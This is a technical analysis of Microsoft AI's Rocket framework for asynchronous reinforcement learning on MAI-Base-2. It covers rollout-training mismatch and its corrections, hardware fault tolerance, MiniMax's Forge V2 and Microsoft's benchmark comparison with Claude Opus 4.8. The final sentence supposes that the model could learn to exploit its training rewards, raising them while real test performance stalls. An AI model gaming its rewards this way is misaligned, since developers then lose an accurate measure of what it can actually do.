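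Keeping the old weights is one solution, but it takes a lot of space for a very large model. With MAI-Thinking-1's settings (new weights every five updates, and rollouts up to 40 updates old), a system would have to keep about eight old copies. Eight copies of MAI-Base-2, at 5.6 terabytes each, would take up about 45 terabytes.

Policy lag can also compound. Li and colleagues explain that outdated rollouts bias the next update, which moves the learner further from the weights that produced the rollouts and makes the following update more biased. Sending fresh weights to the generating software resets this error but does not remove numerical mismatch.

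### Correcting the updates

Many systems deal with both errors by clipping the ratio, as GRPO does, or by discarding tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. This protects training from extreme values but doesn't correct small, consistent errors. A ratio of 1.0101 is well inside any usual limit, so neither method removes a bias of that size.

When the mismatch is large, clipping can remove too much. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a test by the AI company Fireworks on GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model. The two programs' probabilities differed by a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) of about 0.013. This corresponds to a typical difference of about 16% per token if the errors are spread evenly. Clipping discarded around 45% of the tokens, and the model's rewards collapsed near step 20. When Fireworks made the two programs agree exactly in a second run, clipping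 discarded nothing and training stayed stable.

Importance sampling keeps the data and reweights it. In the example with tokens A and B, the learner multiplies the effect of each A by 0.50 ÷ 0.51 and that of each B by 0.50 ÷ 0.49, which removes the bias. But the ratios for rare tokens can become very large, so Yao and colleagues used truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilized training even when the generating software used very low precision. However, the cap brings back some of the bias on the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two programs.

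Marek and Ryabinin propose an alternative, score centering, which estimates the bias and subtracts it. In the same example, it estimates how far the extra A's would push the model on average and removes that amount from the update. In tests on models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, score centering alone did at least as well as importance sampling when low precision caused the mismatch. When outdated weights caused the mismatch, score centering worked best combined with importance sampling.

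Li and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one set of runs, the generating software used 8-bit numbers. In another, the software kept its original weights for all 40 steps, so the policy lag kept growing. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training. After training without either problem, it solved 46.5%.

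| Correction | 8-bit generation | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Clipping (PPO) | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Several methods almost completely repaired the damage from low precision, but none fully repaired the damage from outdated weights. Clipping did unusually badly with outdated weights because this version measured changes only from the start of each batch, so it did not account for the lag that had already built up. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, PPO tolerated outdated weights but failed with low precision.

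Importance sampling stops working when a few ratios dominate. If four samples have ratios of 1, they count as four. If the ratios are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first sample outweighs the rest, and the effective sample size is:

> (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)² ÷ (10² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 169 ÷ 103 = 1.6

Li and colleagues saw importance sampling fail at step 11 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, just when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Their method sends updated weights to the generating software at that point, which prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent.

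For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also have the generating software record which experts processed each token, then have the learner send the token to the same experts instead of using its own router's choices. Wang (2026) calls this method Rollout Routing Replay. It removes the largest jumps in probability, though the learner may still round differently inside each expert.

For a model like MAI-Base-1, with 8 active experts in each of 39 layers, the records contain 312 choices per token. At two bytes per choice, an answer of 128,000 tokens requires about 80 megabytes. Replay also becomes less suitable as policy lag grows, because the current router's choices might differ from the recorded ones for good reason.

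### Making the two systems agree exactly

The remaining option is to remove the mismatch by having both programs compute identical numbers, down to the last bit. Zhang and colleagues, at Google, did this on 64 of the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. They made four changes:

- Both programs add numbers within a chip in the same fixed order, and keep the running total in 32 bits.
- When several chips share a calculation, they first exchange their partial results, and then each chip adds them in the same order.
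- Both programs use the same code to turn the model's output into the probability of a token.
- The learner uses the generating software's own calculations to compute probabilities, with separate code for working out the gradient.

To find remaining errors, they compute each probability a third way, by having the generating software process the finished rollout all at once. If the result differs from the probability recorded during generation, the fault is in the generating software, and if it differs from the learner's probability, the fault is a difference between that software and the learner.

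Exact agreement used to be very slow, because a fixed order prevents the software from choosing the fastest arrangement for each batch. In November 2025 vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated exact agreement on Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, but training took 2.4 times as long. Marek and Ryabinin still considered it impractical in September 2026 because it slowed generation.

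A month later that objection was much weaker. On 14 October the vLLM project reported exact agreement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 8.7% fewer tokens generated per second. At that rate, 30 days of generation would take about 33. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models on 6 November. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* and Franzen's VentureBeat article on the launch of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) give the sizes of the two DeepSeek models.

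| Date | Model | Total parameters | Cost of exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | training 2.4 times slower |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion active) | generation throughput 8.7% lower |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | generation step within 10% of the fast version |

The first figure covers the whole training process and the others cover only generation, so they are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. An AI agent now matches the two programs for each new model. Shen and colleagues had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 working on the day it came out.

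The October result was for synchronous training, where removing the mismatch removes the whole difference. The November post also covers asynchronous training and presents REINFORCE Zero, a method from Nvidia and the startup Inferact. REINFORCE Zero first makes the two programs agree exactly, then corrects for policy lag using importance sampling, without clipping or discarding anything. Exact agreement makes this simpler because the recorded probability equals what the learner would have computed with the old weights. The ratio therefore measures only policy lag, and the system does not need to keep old copies of the model to separate the two errors.

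REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. It ran with policy lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics, and still learned with a lag of 64 on tool-use tasks. Microsoft AI limited the lag to 40 for MAI-Thinking-1.

Training steps were 2.40 times as fast as in synchronous training. Doing the two jobs at the same time can at most double the speed, so some of the gain probably comes from not having to wait for the longest rollout in each batch. The synchronous system in this comparison also used exact agreement, which means that the figure measures the benefit of asynchronous training and leaves out the cost of matching the programs. (It has no connection with the 2.4-fold slowdown of 2025.)

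Policy lag measures the number of updates, not their size, so a lag of 64 may not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that importance sampling failed after 11 steps. Li and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues showing that the risk of collapse depends on the lag multiplied by the learning rate, so 64 small updates may change a model less than 11 large ones. The figures of 64 and 11 also come from different tasks and possibly different optimizers. A developer therefore can't treat 64 as a safe limit without testing it at its own learning rate.

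The evidence on model size is also incomplete. Shen and colleagues' summary gives no model size for the 20,000 updates, the lag of 64 or the 2.40-fold speed-up. The two programs have been matched at 552 billion parameters, about a fifth of the size of MAI-Base-2, but that doesn't test whether a long training run can be completed. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system for models with three trillion parameters, so reinforcement learning at MAI-Base-2's scale is possible.

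## November 2026: what Rocket does

Microsoft AI was already using Rocket by June, when it named the framework in its technical report as the software behind the MAI-Thinking-1 climbs. It had built Rocket because no open-source framework could run asynchronous reinforcement learning across the several thousand GPUs it needed. By November, Microsoft AI had improved parts of Rocket and was using it to train a model nearly three times as large.

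According to the November statement, Rocket can recover from hardware failures without restarting the whole run, change how much hardware it uses mid-run, and keep the numbers consistent between generation and learning. ANI's account in Times of Oman gives no figures and does not explain how these features work. The mechanisms below come from the June report unless stated otherwise, and Microsoft AI may have changed them since.

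### How a task moves through Rocket

Rocket consists of several kinds of programs that pass work to one another. A coding task goes through them like this:

1. The controller, a single program that directs the run, picks the task and sends it to a problem worker.
2. The problem worker requests 16 attempts from the rollout workers. If the pass rate is in the useful range, it requests the full group of 128.
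3. Each rollout worker looks after one attempt. It sends the prompt to a server that runs the model, reads the reply, carries out any commands in it, and puts the results into the next request. The attempt ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or time.
4. The rollout worker grades the attempt by running the tests. For tasks where a judge has to compare several answers, the problem worker does the grading instead, because it has the whole group.
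5. The problem worker converts the rewards into advantages and returns the group to the controller.
6. The controller filters the groups and sends them in batches to the learner, which updates the weights. The learner is YOLO, the same in-house software that Microsoft AI used for pre-training.

The controller can also run the loop synchronously, but Microsoft AI mostly keeps that for small experiments and debugging.

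The "in-house" Rocket framework relies partly on two open-source programs. The servers that run the model use SGLang, and the workers run on Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines. Microsoft AI chose SGLang because it had the features reinforcement learning needs, made it easy to experiment with open models, and was developing quickly.

### Most of the GPUs write answers

Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement-learning job before June used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. 4,096 of them generated rollouts and 768 ran the learner, so generation accounts for most of the compute. Generation also affects the quality of training, because a rollout that takes longer to generate is more out of date when the learner receives it.

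For science and mathematics questions, the main limit is memory. While a server writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Because answers can be up to 128,000 tokens long, the cache determines how many answers a server can write at once.

In five out of six of the model's layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, so the server can discard older cache entries in those layers. For an answer of 128,000 tokens, this leaves about 17% of the full cache. Microsoft AI has to switch off prefix caching, which would keep the old entries in case another request could use them.

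Microsoft AI leaves prefix caching on for coding tasks because they involve many short replies, and each request repeats the whole exchange so far. Suppose a task takes 80 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. Without the cache, the servers would process 3.24 million tokens. With it, they process each token once, for a total of 80,000, and read the other 97.5% of the 3.24 million from the cache. Microsoft AI reports a cache hit rate of 97% to 98% in its runs.

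### Sending out new weights

Every few updates, the learner has to send its new weights to all the generating servers. The two sides divide the weights among their GPUs differently, which makes this harder than copying a file.

Suppose a matrix has 12,000 rows. The learner splits it across three GPUs with 4,000 rows each, and a generating server splits it across two GPUs with 6,000 each. The learner's middle GPU holds rows 4,001 to 8,000, so it must send half of them to each of the server's GPUs. The two sides may also use different number formats.

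Rocket works out all these overlaps once, when the job starts, and makes a plan that lists each piece's sender, receiver, size in bytes and any conversion it needs. Each learner GPU then sends only the rows that each receiver needs, and no machine has to assemble the full matrix. Rocket sends one piece while it packs the next and unpacks the previous one.

The plan covers one learner and one generating server, and Rocket applies it to however many servers are running, so it stays valid when a server fails, joins or is replaced. Rocket can also split the transfers among groups of learner GPUs. In Microsoft AI's example, four groups each supply nine of 36 servers in parallel, so a failure during one transfer affects only nine servers.

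At 16 bits per weight, each server needs 5.6 terabytes of data for MAI-Base-2, so a fleet of 36 servers would receive about 200 terabytes at every transfer.

### An example: how often thousands of GPUs fail

Suppose that a GPU, together with its share of the surrounding server and network, fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. (This is an assumption for the sake of the example. Microsoft AI has given no failure rate for Rocket.) Someone with one GPU might never see a failure, but a large cluster has them daily:

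| GPUs | Average time between failures | Failures in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years | 0.01 |
| 768 (the learner in the June job) | 65 hours | 11 |
| 4,096 (generation in the June job) | 12 hours | 59 |
| 4,864 (the whole June job) | 10 hours | 70 |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 144 |

If a single failure forced the June job to start again from the beginning, it would have about a 10% chance of running for a day without a restart, and about a one in 12 million chance of running for a week.

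Developers avoid this by saving checkpoints, copies of the training state from which a run can resume, but resuming takes time. If each of the 70 failures stopped the whole job for an hour, the job would lose 70 hours, almost 10% of the month. The generating servers work independently of one another, so a well-designed system can keep running when one fails. If only the 11 failures in the learner stopped the job, it would lose 11 hours, or 1.5% of the month.

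Pre-training has no such advantage, since all the GPUs work together on every update. Microsoft AI measured how much time problems took up for MAI-Base-1 using "goodput", the time a run would have taken without them divided by the time it actually took. Goodput was 90% on about 8,000 GPUs, with 51 hours lost, which implies a run of about three weeks.

Training was stopped for only 14 of those 51 hours. Repeating work done since the last checkpoint took another 6.5 hours. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from training that ran slowly because of problems such as network trouble and time spent saving checkpoints. Microsoft may have meant this kind of loss when it referred to "system inefficiencies" in November. Microsoft AI has not published a goodput figure for reinforcement learning.

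### Recovering from failures

In the June version of Rocket, each generating server regularly checks itself by requesting text from its own model. If the check fails, the server shuts down so that the system can start a clean replacement. The router, which distributes requests among the servers, stops accepting new requests when servers become unhealthy and tests the servers in several stages before it accepts requests again. It also limits how many requests can pile up at a slow server.

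When a request fails, the rollout worker sends it to another server. If a server crashes while the model is on step 60 of a coding task, for example, the worker still has the results of the first 59 steps and needs to repeat only the current request. The new server has to rebuild the KV cache for the task, but that takes much less work than restarting the task. If the rollout worker itself fails, the problem worker requests a new attempt.

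A separate monitor counts how many programs of each kind are still running. If there are too few of any kind, it restarts the whole job. Another monitor watches for cases where the learner has stopped making updates even though every program appears to be running.

Starting a replacement server takes a while. Nvidia's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* (2026) describes the usual "cold restart", in which the server loads the weights from storage, compiles the small programs that run on the GPU, and records the sequences of operations it will replay later. Nvidia offers software that shortens recovery to seconds. Microsoft AI hasn't said whether Rocket does anything similar.

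Cold restarts are a bigger problem for MAI-Base-2 than for its predecessor. A GB300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a 16-bit copy of MAI-Thinking-1 fits on seven, while a copy of MAI-Base-2 needs at least 20, not counting the KV cache. A single broken GPU can therefore leave at least 19 healthy ones idle until the server restarts.

A failure in the learner is more serious because its GPUs hold different parts of the same calculation. To limit the lost work, YOLO saves checkpoints with little interruption to training. It copies the weights into ordinary computer memory during a training step, and a background process uploads them to Azure storage while the GPUs keep training. With hourly checkpoints, a failure would set training back by half an hour on average, plus the time to restart.

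*RLAX* (2025), a paper about a reinforcement-learning system for TPUs, describes a simple way to make such restarts safe. Only the controller initiates actions, and it can repeat any of them without changing the result. If the system loses everything in memory, the controller reads the last checkpoint, finds where the run had got to, and continues. The designers wanted the run to survive "preemption", when a cluster takes machines away for other work.

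According to ANI, Rocket can now continue after a failure "without restarting the entire process", but ANI doesn't say which kinds of failure this covers. It could just describe what Rocket already did in June, when the rest of the job kept running after the loss of a generating server. It would be an advance if Rocket could now replace a broken GPU in the learner while the job continued. That seems feasible, since the learner keeps more than one full copy of the weights, and a replacement GPU could get its share from a surviving copy instead of from storage.

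Checkpoints protect a run against crashes, but they help less when the weights themselves are bad, as in the MAI-Thinking-1 climbs that collapsed. A faulty chip can do similar harm if it gives wrong results without crashing, so Microsoft AI tries to keep unhealthy devices out of its jobs. It also keeps the GPUs adding numbers in the same order after a restart, so that a resumed run produces the same results as an uninterrupted one. An engineer can then repeat a suspicious step and see whether the result changes.

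### Changing the amount of hardware during a run

A fixed division of GPUs between generation and learning rarely suits a whole run. If the 4,096 generating GPUs take 30 minutes to produce a batch and the learner takes 20 minutes to process it, the learner is idle for a third of the time. Increasing the number of generating GPUs by half, to 6,144, would cut generation time to 20 minutes, the same as the learner's.

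The right balance also shifts during training. In the MAI-Thinking-1 climbs, the maximum answer length rose from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and coding tasks loaded the servers differently from mathematics tasks. A developer who can't change the balance during a run has to accept the waste or restart the job with a new layout.

ANI reports only that Rocket lets Microsoft AI "adjust computing resources". The June design already had much of what this requires for generating servers, because a new server can receive weights under the existing transfer plan. So Microsoft AI could probably add and remove them without much difficulty.

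Resizing the learner is harder because the weights and the optimizer's running averages are split across its GPUs, and changing the number of GPUs generally changes the split. Rocket would have to move terabytes of data and make a new transfer plan, which in June it made only at the start of a job. Microsoft has not said whether the November claim includes the learner.

Changing the hardware can also make results less numerically consistent. If a calculation moves from eight GPUs to 16, the system may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Adding whole servers while keeping the layout of each one fixed is safer. But in the learner, even an extra full copy of the model changes how the system sums the gradients, so a resized run will not exactly reproduce the original.

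### Keeping generation and learning consistent

Rocket's two halves run different software, SGLang and YOLO, which can give the same token slightly different probabilities. In June, Microsoft AI reduced this mismatch by having YOLO reuse SGLang's choices of experts and lists of excluded tokens. The company also used the 16-bit format bfloat16 in both halves, because the lower-precision formats it tried gave larger differences and less stable training.

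Microsoft AI chose to use 16 bits for generation for the sake of stability. Eight-bit weights would take up half the memory, which for MAI-Base-2 means 2.8 terabytes per server instead of 5.6, and would leave more room for the KV cache.

These measures reduce the differences but do not eliminate them, because the two programs still do their arithmetic differently. *RLAX* goes further by making the learner's probability calculations match those of the generating software. By early November, Shen and colleagues had public software in which the two sides' probabilities matched exactly, but it uses vLLM for generation, so Microsoft AI could not have used it in Rocket without changes.

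ANI reported that Microsoft had improved Rocket "to maintain numerical consistency" between the two sides. That could mean exact agreement or just a smaller difference than in June. The distinction matters because small biases build up over a long run. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the average difference in probability at the start of the run and after several weeks.

### MiniMax's Forge V2

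The best public comparison for Rocket is Forge V2.0, a reinforcement-learning framework that the Chinese company MiniMax described on 4 December, eleven days after Microsoft's announcement. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) introduced the first version in February, which was meant to train models inside any agent software, including software whose inner workings Forge had no access to. The second version focuses on scale, with models of three trillion parameters, contexts of a million tokens, and clusters of 10,000 accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips).

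MiniMax used it to train M4, which has 2.74 trillion total parameters and 66 billion active ones. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion and 80 billion, so the two frameworks must handle models of almost the same size. The big difference in the evidence is that MiniMax has finished and released M4, while Microsoft is still training its model.

MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning. If Microsoft used the same share of GPU time for MAI-Base-2, reinforcement learning would take about 122,000 GPU-days, or 25 days on a job the size of the one in June. A larger share or a smaller cluster would easily extend the run to months.

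**Failures.** MiniMax built fault tolerance into the generating and training software, the clusters, and the sandboxes (isolated environments where the model runs programs), so a single failure in any of these no longer interrupts training. Sandbox failures matter because there can be around a million sandboxes, far more than there are chips. Microsoft AI's June system also retries failed work, but the company has not said how many sandboxes Rocket can handle.

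**Hardware.** M4 runs on chips from several makers, including Huawei and Alibaba's chip company T-Head, because MiniMax can't get enough of any one kind. Forge coordinates generation and training across these chips, according to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, a Chinese trade-press account of M4's technical report. MiniMax trained specialists on 28 separate tracks, which can run in parallel on different clusters, and then merged the specialists. Splitting training this way offers a different kind of flexibility from resizing a single run. Microsoft AI similarly used three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1.

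MiniMax also merges its specialists differently from Microsoft AI, which fine-tuned one model on answers that the specialists had written. MiniMax has the combined model attempt the tasks itself, and the relevant specialist scores each token of the attempt. The specialists don't have to carry out the tasks again, which saves a lot of generation. MiniMax starts with the opening parts of long attempts and gradually extends them. On three tests of coding and automation, the combined model matched or slightly beat the specialists, and training it took about 40% of the GPU time that training on full attempts would have taken.

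**Memory.** A context of a million tokens requires a very large KV cache. M4's attention design needs a quarter as much cache per token as MiniMax's previous design. MiniMax also built MFlashKV to work with this design. During generation, MFlashKV moves most of the cache from the chips' own memory to solid-state drives. It predicts which parts of the cache the model will need soon and loads them while the chips are working on an earlier layer.

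MiniMax generates rollouts with 4-bit weights, whereas Microsoft AI used 16 bits in June. The 4-bit weights save memory but can hide the effects of training. A common 4-bit format can represent 1 and 1.5 but nothing in between. If the learner raises a weight from 1 to 1.1, ordinary rounding turns it back into 1, so the change doesn't affect the rollouts.

One of MiniMax's remedies is to round weights randomly, so that 1.1 becomes 1.5 with a probability of 20% and 1 with a probability of 80%, which averages 1.1. Each weight is still wrong, but the update takes effect on average across billions of weights. The other remedy is to start the learner from high-precision weights instead of ones rounded to 4 bits. This probably helps because some high-precision weights start close to a rounding boundary, so even a small update pushes them over it.

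MiniMax handles rollouts from older weights with an algorithm called CISPO, which limits each token's importance ratio. If the limit is 5 and a token in a right answer has a ratio of 8, CISPO counts the ratio as 5. The same token would have no effect on the update under the objective Microsoft AI described in June, because its ratio is above the upper limit.

雷峰网 reports that MiniMax also adjusted a small constant in AdamW, the optimizer it uses for some parts of the model, because weak gradients were slowly shifting the weights over long runs. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size plus this constant. If the constant is 10⁻¹², a negligible gradient of 10⁻⁹ still produces a nearly full-sized step, but if it is 10⁻⁸, the step is about 9% as large. This drift would remain even if generation and learning agreed exactly.

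The table sets out what the two companies have disclosed:

| | Rocket, June 2026 | Rocket, November 2026 | Forge V2, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | MAI-Thinking-1, about 1 trillion parameters | MAI-Base-2, 2.8 trillion | M4, 2.74 trillion |
| Chips | up to 4,864 GB300 | "thousands" of GPUs | 10,000, from several makers |
| Longest text | answers of 128,000 tokens | undisclosed | context of 1 million tokens |
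| Weights used for generation | 16-bit | undisclosed | 4-bit |
| Algorithm | modified GRPO | undisclosed | CISPO |
| After a failure | retries the work, and restarts the job if too few programs remain | continues without a full restart | single failures do not interrupt training |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | undisclosed | undisclosed | 20% of pre-training |

MiniMax's account shows that a company can train a model of this size with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 chips, which makes Microsoft's general claim easy to believe. Like Microsoft's account, it comes from the developer, and it does not prove that Rocket works the same way.

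### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft AI has not published Rocket's code, so outside engineers can't test how it handles failures or measure its numerical mismatch. The company also hasn't said how many GPUs the current run uses. "Thousands" could describe either a job like the one in June, which would have room for at most about 200 generating servers of MAI-Base-2's size, or the 16,000 GPUs that finished pre-training the model in September.

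The algorithm is uncertain too. Microsoft AI probably started from its modified version of GRPO, because it had tuned that method over thousands of updates. But a larger model might need different limits, and between June and November other developers published several new ways of handling old rollouts.

Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-2 for 38 days in August and September and announced the finished model on 15 October. Pre-training can't have ended before about 7 September, so reinforcement learning on the finished model had run for at most eleven weeks when Microsoft announced Rocket's results on 23 November. If pre-training ended in the last days of September, the limit is about eight weeks. So, at least for MAI-Base-2, the claim that Rocket supports runs of "months" partly describes what the framework is designed to do.

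Those weeks may not have been one continuous climb, since Microsoft AI restarted the MAI-Thinking-1 climbs several times. The company has not said how many updates MAI-Base-2 has had since September, or whether it has had to restart that climb too.

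## November 2026: the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8

Microsoft AI has reported only one result from this training run, a ranking against other models. According to ANI's account in Times of Oman, the model had recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on an aggregate of public and private reasoning tests and was on track to pass GPT-5.6 Sol in the coming weeks. ANI gives no scores, chart or list of tests, so the sizes of the lead over Claude and the remaining gap to GPT-5.6 Sol are unclear. As of early December, Microsoft had not announced that the model had closed that gap.

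### What an aggregate score measures

An aggregate combines the scores from several tests into one number, usually a weighted average. This has real advantages over a single test. Lucky results partly cancel out, and a model that is good at only one kind of question can't get very far. But the order of two models can depend on the weights:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Plain average | Test 1 counted twice |
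|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 45 | 65.0 | 68.8 |

The choice of tests matters just as much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for GPT-5.6 Sol, gives scores for both Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. If the aggregate were the average of GPQA Diamond (science questions) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming tasks), Opus 4.8 would lead by 80.6 to 79.6. If ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) replaced SWE-Bench Pro, Sol would lead by 51.2 to 46.8. Microsoft's forecast implies that Sol scores higher than Opus 4.8 on Microsoft's aggregate, but the size of the gap depends on which tests Microsoft included.

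A faulty test can also distort the total. In July OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI announced this then because it was about to launch a model that scored 64.6% on the test, against 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If OpenAI's estimate is right, Fable 5 must have passed some of the broken tasks, since only about 70% of the tasks are sound.

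The answers to private tests are less likely to have leaked into the training data, but outsiders can't check the tests, and a developer tends to write them for the skills it is also training. Bakouch raised much the same problem about the pre-training results.

A narrow lead may also be due to chance, since a score of 80% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The risk is greater with a model still in training, because its developer can test one checkpoint after another and announce the first that comes out ahead. Developers routinely use benchmark scores to decide which checkpoint to release, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*.

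### Effort, tools and test software

Reasoning models usually score higher with more reasoning time, so a fair comparison has to specify how much time each one gets. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.7 points lower at medium effort than at its best. OpenAI's "ultra" setting, which runs four copies of the model in parallel by default, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% to 91.9%.

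Tools can make a bigger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.6% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and 83.4% when it could also run Python code. Running code in effect makes the test easier, because the model can write a short program to check its arithmetic.

The software around the model also affects its score, especially in agent tests, where it determines which commands the model can use and how much time it has. Digital Applied (2026) reported a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 78.2% for GPT-5.5 in May, while OpenAI's July table lists 85.6% for the same model and test. Both figures may be correct, but the 7.4-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between rival models.

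Microsoft has not said what effort settings or tools it allowed Claude Opus 4.8. If it gave its own model a very large reasoning budget and ran Claude at a default setting, some of its model's lead would come from the difference in budget.

### How the two rivals compare

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026. It immediately took first place on the Intelligence Index, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 61.4 points to GPT-5.5's 60.2. Claude Fable 5 had overtaken it by 9 July, when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available after a limited preview, so Opus 4.8 led the index for six weeks at most.

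These are some of the results for both models in OpenAI's announcement:

| Test | What it covers | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | agent work, coding, science, general ability | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 92.0% | 94.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | abstract reasoning | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | programming tasks | 69.2% | 64.6% |
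| Coding Agent Index v1.1 | programming as an agent | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| BrowseComp | research on the web | 84.3% | 90.4% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | professional work | 1,600 Elo | 1,748 Elo |
| GDP.pdf | questions about professional documents | 22.5% | 30.7% |

The two models are almost level on GPQA Diamond, where both are close to the maximum, but they are much further apart on professional work. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor will beat another, and a gap of 148 points means that GPT-5.6 Sol should win about 70% of direct comparisons.

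A model could match GPT-5.6 Sol on reasoning questions and still be clearly worse as an agent. A reasoning question normally includes all the information the model needs, while an agent has to find that information, choose among tools, and detect when an earlier step has gone wrong, sometimes over hours of work. MAI-Thinking-1 had this weakness in June, when it was near the top in mathematics but far behind on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft's November claim covers only reasoning, so it is not evidence that MAI-Base-2 has overcome the weakness.

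Both rivals were also out of date by the time Microsoft made the comparison. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released its GPT-6 models, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* now marks that model as deprecated and recommends GPT-6 Sol instead.

The newer models' lead varies by test. Surge AI, which publishes *DAYJOB*, also runs the GDP.pdf test, where it gives GPT-5.6 Sol 30.7%, the same score OpenAI reports. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 30.6%, eight points higher than Opus 4.8 but about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35%. On a test of reading specialized charts, Surge AI reports 66.3% for Opus 5.5 and 53.6% for GPT-6 Sol.

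### How many months behind?

The Intelligence Index allows a rough estimate of how far Microsoft is behind the leading public models. Claude Opus 4.8 took first place on the index in late May, and Microsoft announced on 23 November that its model had passed Opus 4.8. If Microsoft's model did as well on the index as on the company's own aggregate, it would be about six months behind. Passing GPT-5.6 Sol just before Christmas would hardly change the estimate, because that would be about five and a half months after Sol's general release.

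This estimate uses the order of the models and their dates because the scores are hard to compare over time. Opus 4.8 had 61.4 points in May, according to Digital Applied, but 55.7 in OpenAI's table six weeks later. GPT-5.5 fell by a similar amount. The July table uses version 4.1 of the index, which was evidently harder than the May version, so the lower scores don't mean that either model had become worse.

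Six months probably understates Microsoft's lag. The index includes a lot of agent work, where Microsoft has yet to show that it has caught up. When Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in restricted use. Microsoft is also comparing an unreleased model with products that customers could already buy. Anthropic must have had Opus 4.8 working some time before May, and Microsoft still has to turn its model into a product. For MAI-Thinking-1, that meant merging specialist models and then training the merged model for safety and style. If Microsoft is following the same plan, the model that passed Claude may be a reasoning specialist, which would not have to be good at everything Claude does.

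The pre-training dates suggest a similar lag. OpenAI finished pre-training "Spud", the base model behind GPT-5.6, in March, according to mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises*. Microsoft announced about seven months later, on 15 October, that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. OpenAI took about four months to get from the base model to general release. At the same pace, Microsoft would have a finished model by about mid-February 2027.

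Microsoft's rivals will keep improving too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also described gains from reinforcement learning as log-linear, as SemiAnalysis noted, so Anthropic can improve its models further in the same way as Microsoft. Microsoft will narrow the gap only if it improves faster than the leaders, and one crossing is not enough to tell whether it is doing so.

### The forecast about GPT-5.6 Sol

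A released model's score on a fixed set of tests stays roughly constant, so Microsoft can extend its own rising curve and see where the two lines meet. With log-linear improvement, the waiting time depends on the gap and on how much each doubling of training adds:

> extra weeks = weeks so far × (2^(gap ÷ gain per doubling) − 1)

Suppose the run had lasted eight weeks when the model drew level with Opus 4.8, and the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol on Microsoft's aggregate was 3.2 points, as it is on the Intelligence Index. (Both numbers are assumptions, since Microsoft has published neither.)

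| Gain per doubling | Extra weeks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 4.5 |
| 2 points | 16 |

A crossing in "the coming weeks" is therefore plausible if the climb is fairly steep, but a flatter curve would put it in the spring. Anyone with the actual chart could easily calculate the date.

The formula also assumes a constant number of updates per week. Microsoft AI raised the maximum answer length in stages during the MAI-Thinking-1 climbs, and longer answers take longer to generate. Unless Microsoft adds hardware or speeds up generation, updates will slow down just as the model needs more of them.

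The curve may also flatten as scores approach 100%. A model at 92% on GPQA Diamond can gain at most eight more points, and errors in the questions may make some of those unreachable. If several tests in the aggregate are already near their limits, most of the improvement has to come from the others.

The run also has to avoid serious training problems. A collapse like those in the earlier climbs could delay it by weeks. More subtly, the model could learn to exploit the training rewards, so that they keep rising while the test scores stop improving.

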